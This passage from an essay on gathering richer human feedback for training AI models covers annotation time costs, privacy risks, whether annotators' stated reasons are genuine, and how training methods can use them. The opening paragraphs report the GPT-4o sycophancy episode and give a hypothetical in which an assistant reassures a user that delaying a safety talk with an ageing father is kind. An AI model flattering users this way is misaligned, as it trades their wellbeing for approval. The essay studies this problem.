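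OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memories of earlier conversations, so we can't tell how much damage the thumbs ratings did by themselves. But the episode suggests that collecting more feedback of the same kind can fail to expose a problem. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update.

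In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Suppose the user with the ageing father asks whether the talk about driving can wait until after Christmas, and the assistant replies that waiting is thoughtful and kind. The relieved user clicks thumbs-up, and nobody later changes that rating, even if the father has an accident in December.

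Asking for a reason might not have helped, because the user could honestly have written that the answer was supportive. Asking a few weeks later how things had turned out would be more informative, although many users wouldn't reply and the outcome would depend on many things besides the answer.

### Time and privacy

The cost of asking for more depends heavily on the task:

| What people did | Time |
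|---|---|
| Marked passages while comparing two long responses | 36 seconds more per pair |
| Explained earlier choices between screens | 2 to 3 minutes per pair |
| Discussed and voted on values | 15 minutes for one question |
| Connected their background to fairness judgments | 32 minutes for two texts |
| Completed PRISM's survey and about six conversations | 70 minutes |
| Took part in a workshop on their own chatbot problems | 3 hours, plus a diary |

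Marking passages added only 9% to annotators' time, because an ordinary comparison already took them 419 seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that people who compare two long, difficult responses must work out their reasons anyway. Writing a reason adds proportionally more time when the comparison is quick. Participants in the study of phone screens took only 15 to 24 seconds to make each choice, and seven or eight times as long to explain it.

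The fairness study's method would be expensive to use on every item. Its participants earned £9 an hour and spent about 16 minutes per text. At that rate, annotating as many items as there are comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset would take about 62,000 hours and cost about £560,000 in pay. Annotating one item in twenty would cost about £28,000. Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving the method for high-stakes or morally complex cases, which is sensible if the developer can identify them. Items on which annotators disagree would be an obvious place to start.

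Circumstances are also harder to anonymise than ratings. Arzberger and colleagues warn that details that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. An annotator's age, ethnicity and region may fit thousands of people, but adding a disability and a story about a father's accident may leave only one. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' names with codes in PRISM and forbid users of the data to identify them, but accept that risks remain. Developers can reduce these risks by storing a short category, such as "has cared for a parent", and deleting the story.

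### Whether the reasons are the real ones

People asked to explain a choice may invent a reason that sounds good. Liscio and colleagues note the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that moral choices come from intuition rather than deliberation. They reply that they want only to support public participation with reasons people have considered, not to model how people make moral decisions. This reply is fair for a town's energy policy, where citizens should be able to defend their votes, but weaker for a developer who wants to predict which response someone will prefer.

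Peng and colleagues split their prompts into halves and checked whether each person gave the same kinds of reasons in both. The correlation between halves was 0.92 for readability versus visual polish and 0.53 for light versus dark colours. People's explanations were therefore fairly consistent, which is some evidence that they don't simply invent reasons for each case. But a person could also have a favourite explanation that has little to do with their choices.

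The same researchers also made a more direct comparison between written preferences and choices. Twelve new users described the interfaces they liked and then made eight comparisons. One system used the written description to select new designs for them, and another used the eight choices to select from the same designs. The system that used the choices won 60% of its comparisons with the other systems in the study, while the one that used the description won 51%.

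The second system's advantage may not show that choices are more informative than words, because it also had 12,000 choices made by earlier participants. In a separate test, it predicted people's preferences correctly 61.1% of the time before it was given any of their own choices and 62.1% after it was given eight, so most of its advantage probably came from the data on what other people liked.

A better way to test a stated reason is to change what it mentions. If an annotator says that A is too harsh, the developer can soften A and ask whether that person now likes it better. CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama make this kind of change but assumed that the revised version was an improvement. They acknowledge that some intermediate versions may have been worse, for example because one softened sentence no longer matched the rest. Developers could check both the stated reasons and the quality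 of the revisions by showing a sample of the revisions to the annotators who had asked for them.

### Whether training can use the information

Standard training methods need pairs or scores, so someone has to convert a reason into one or the other. Rewriting a disliked passage produces a pair, but the two responses are almost identical. CH-Wang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO sometimes failed completely on such pairs, and most of their results depend on a DPO variant designed for such pairs. They tested only one small model, so it isn't clear whether today's leading models would benefit.

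Written values are easier to use when a model is the judge. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest finding the highest-ranked value for the situation and having people or a language model rate how well each response follows it. This would let a developer trace a rating back to a particular value and the people who proposed it, but it would leave much of the interpretation to the rater.

An annotator's circumstances can be included in the reward model's input, as in the experiments that gave models the missing context. But this helps only if the assistant will know the same kind of facts about its users. If the data showed that women prefer B, for example, the assistant would have to know or guess each user's gender to use this, and would then give women different advice because of what other women chose. Arzberger and colleagues warn that this kind of personalisation can lead to profiling and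 entrench biases.

Facts about the case are easier to use because the assistant can ask the user for them. The annotation screen could collect annotators' assumptions with one extra question, "What did you assume about the father?", without asking about their own lives.
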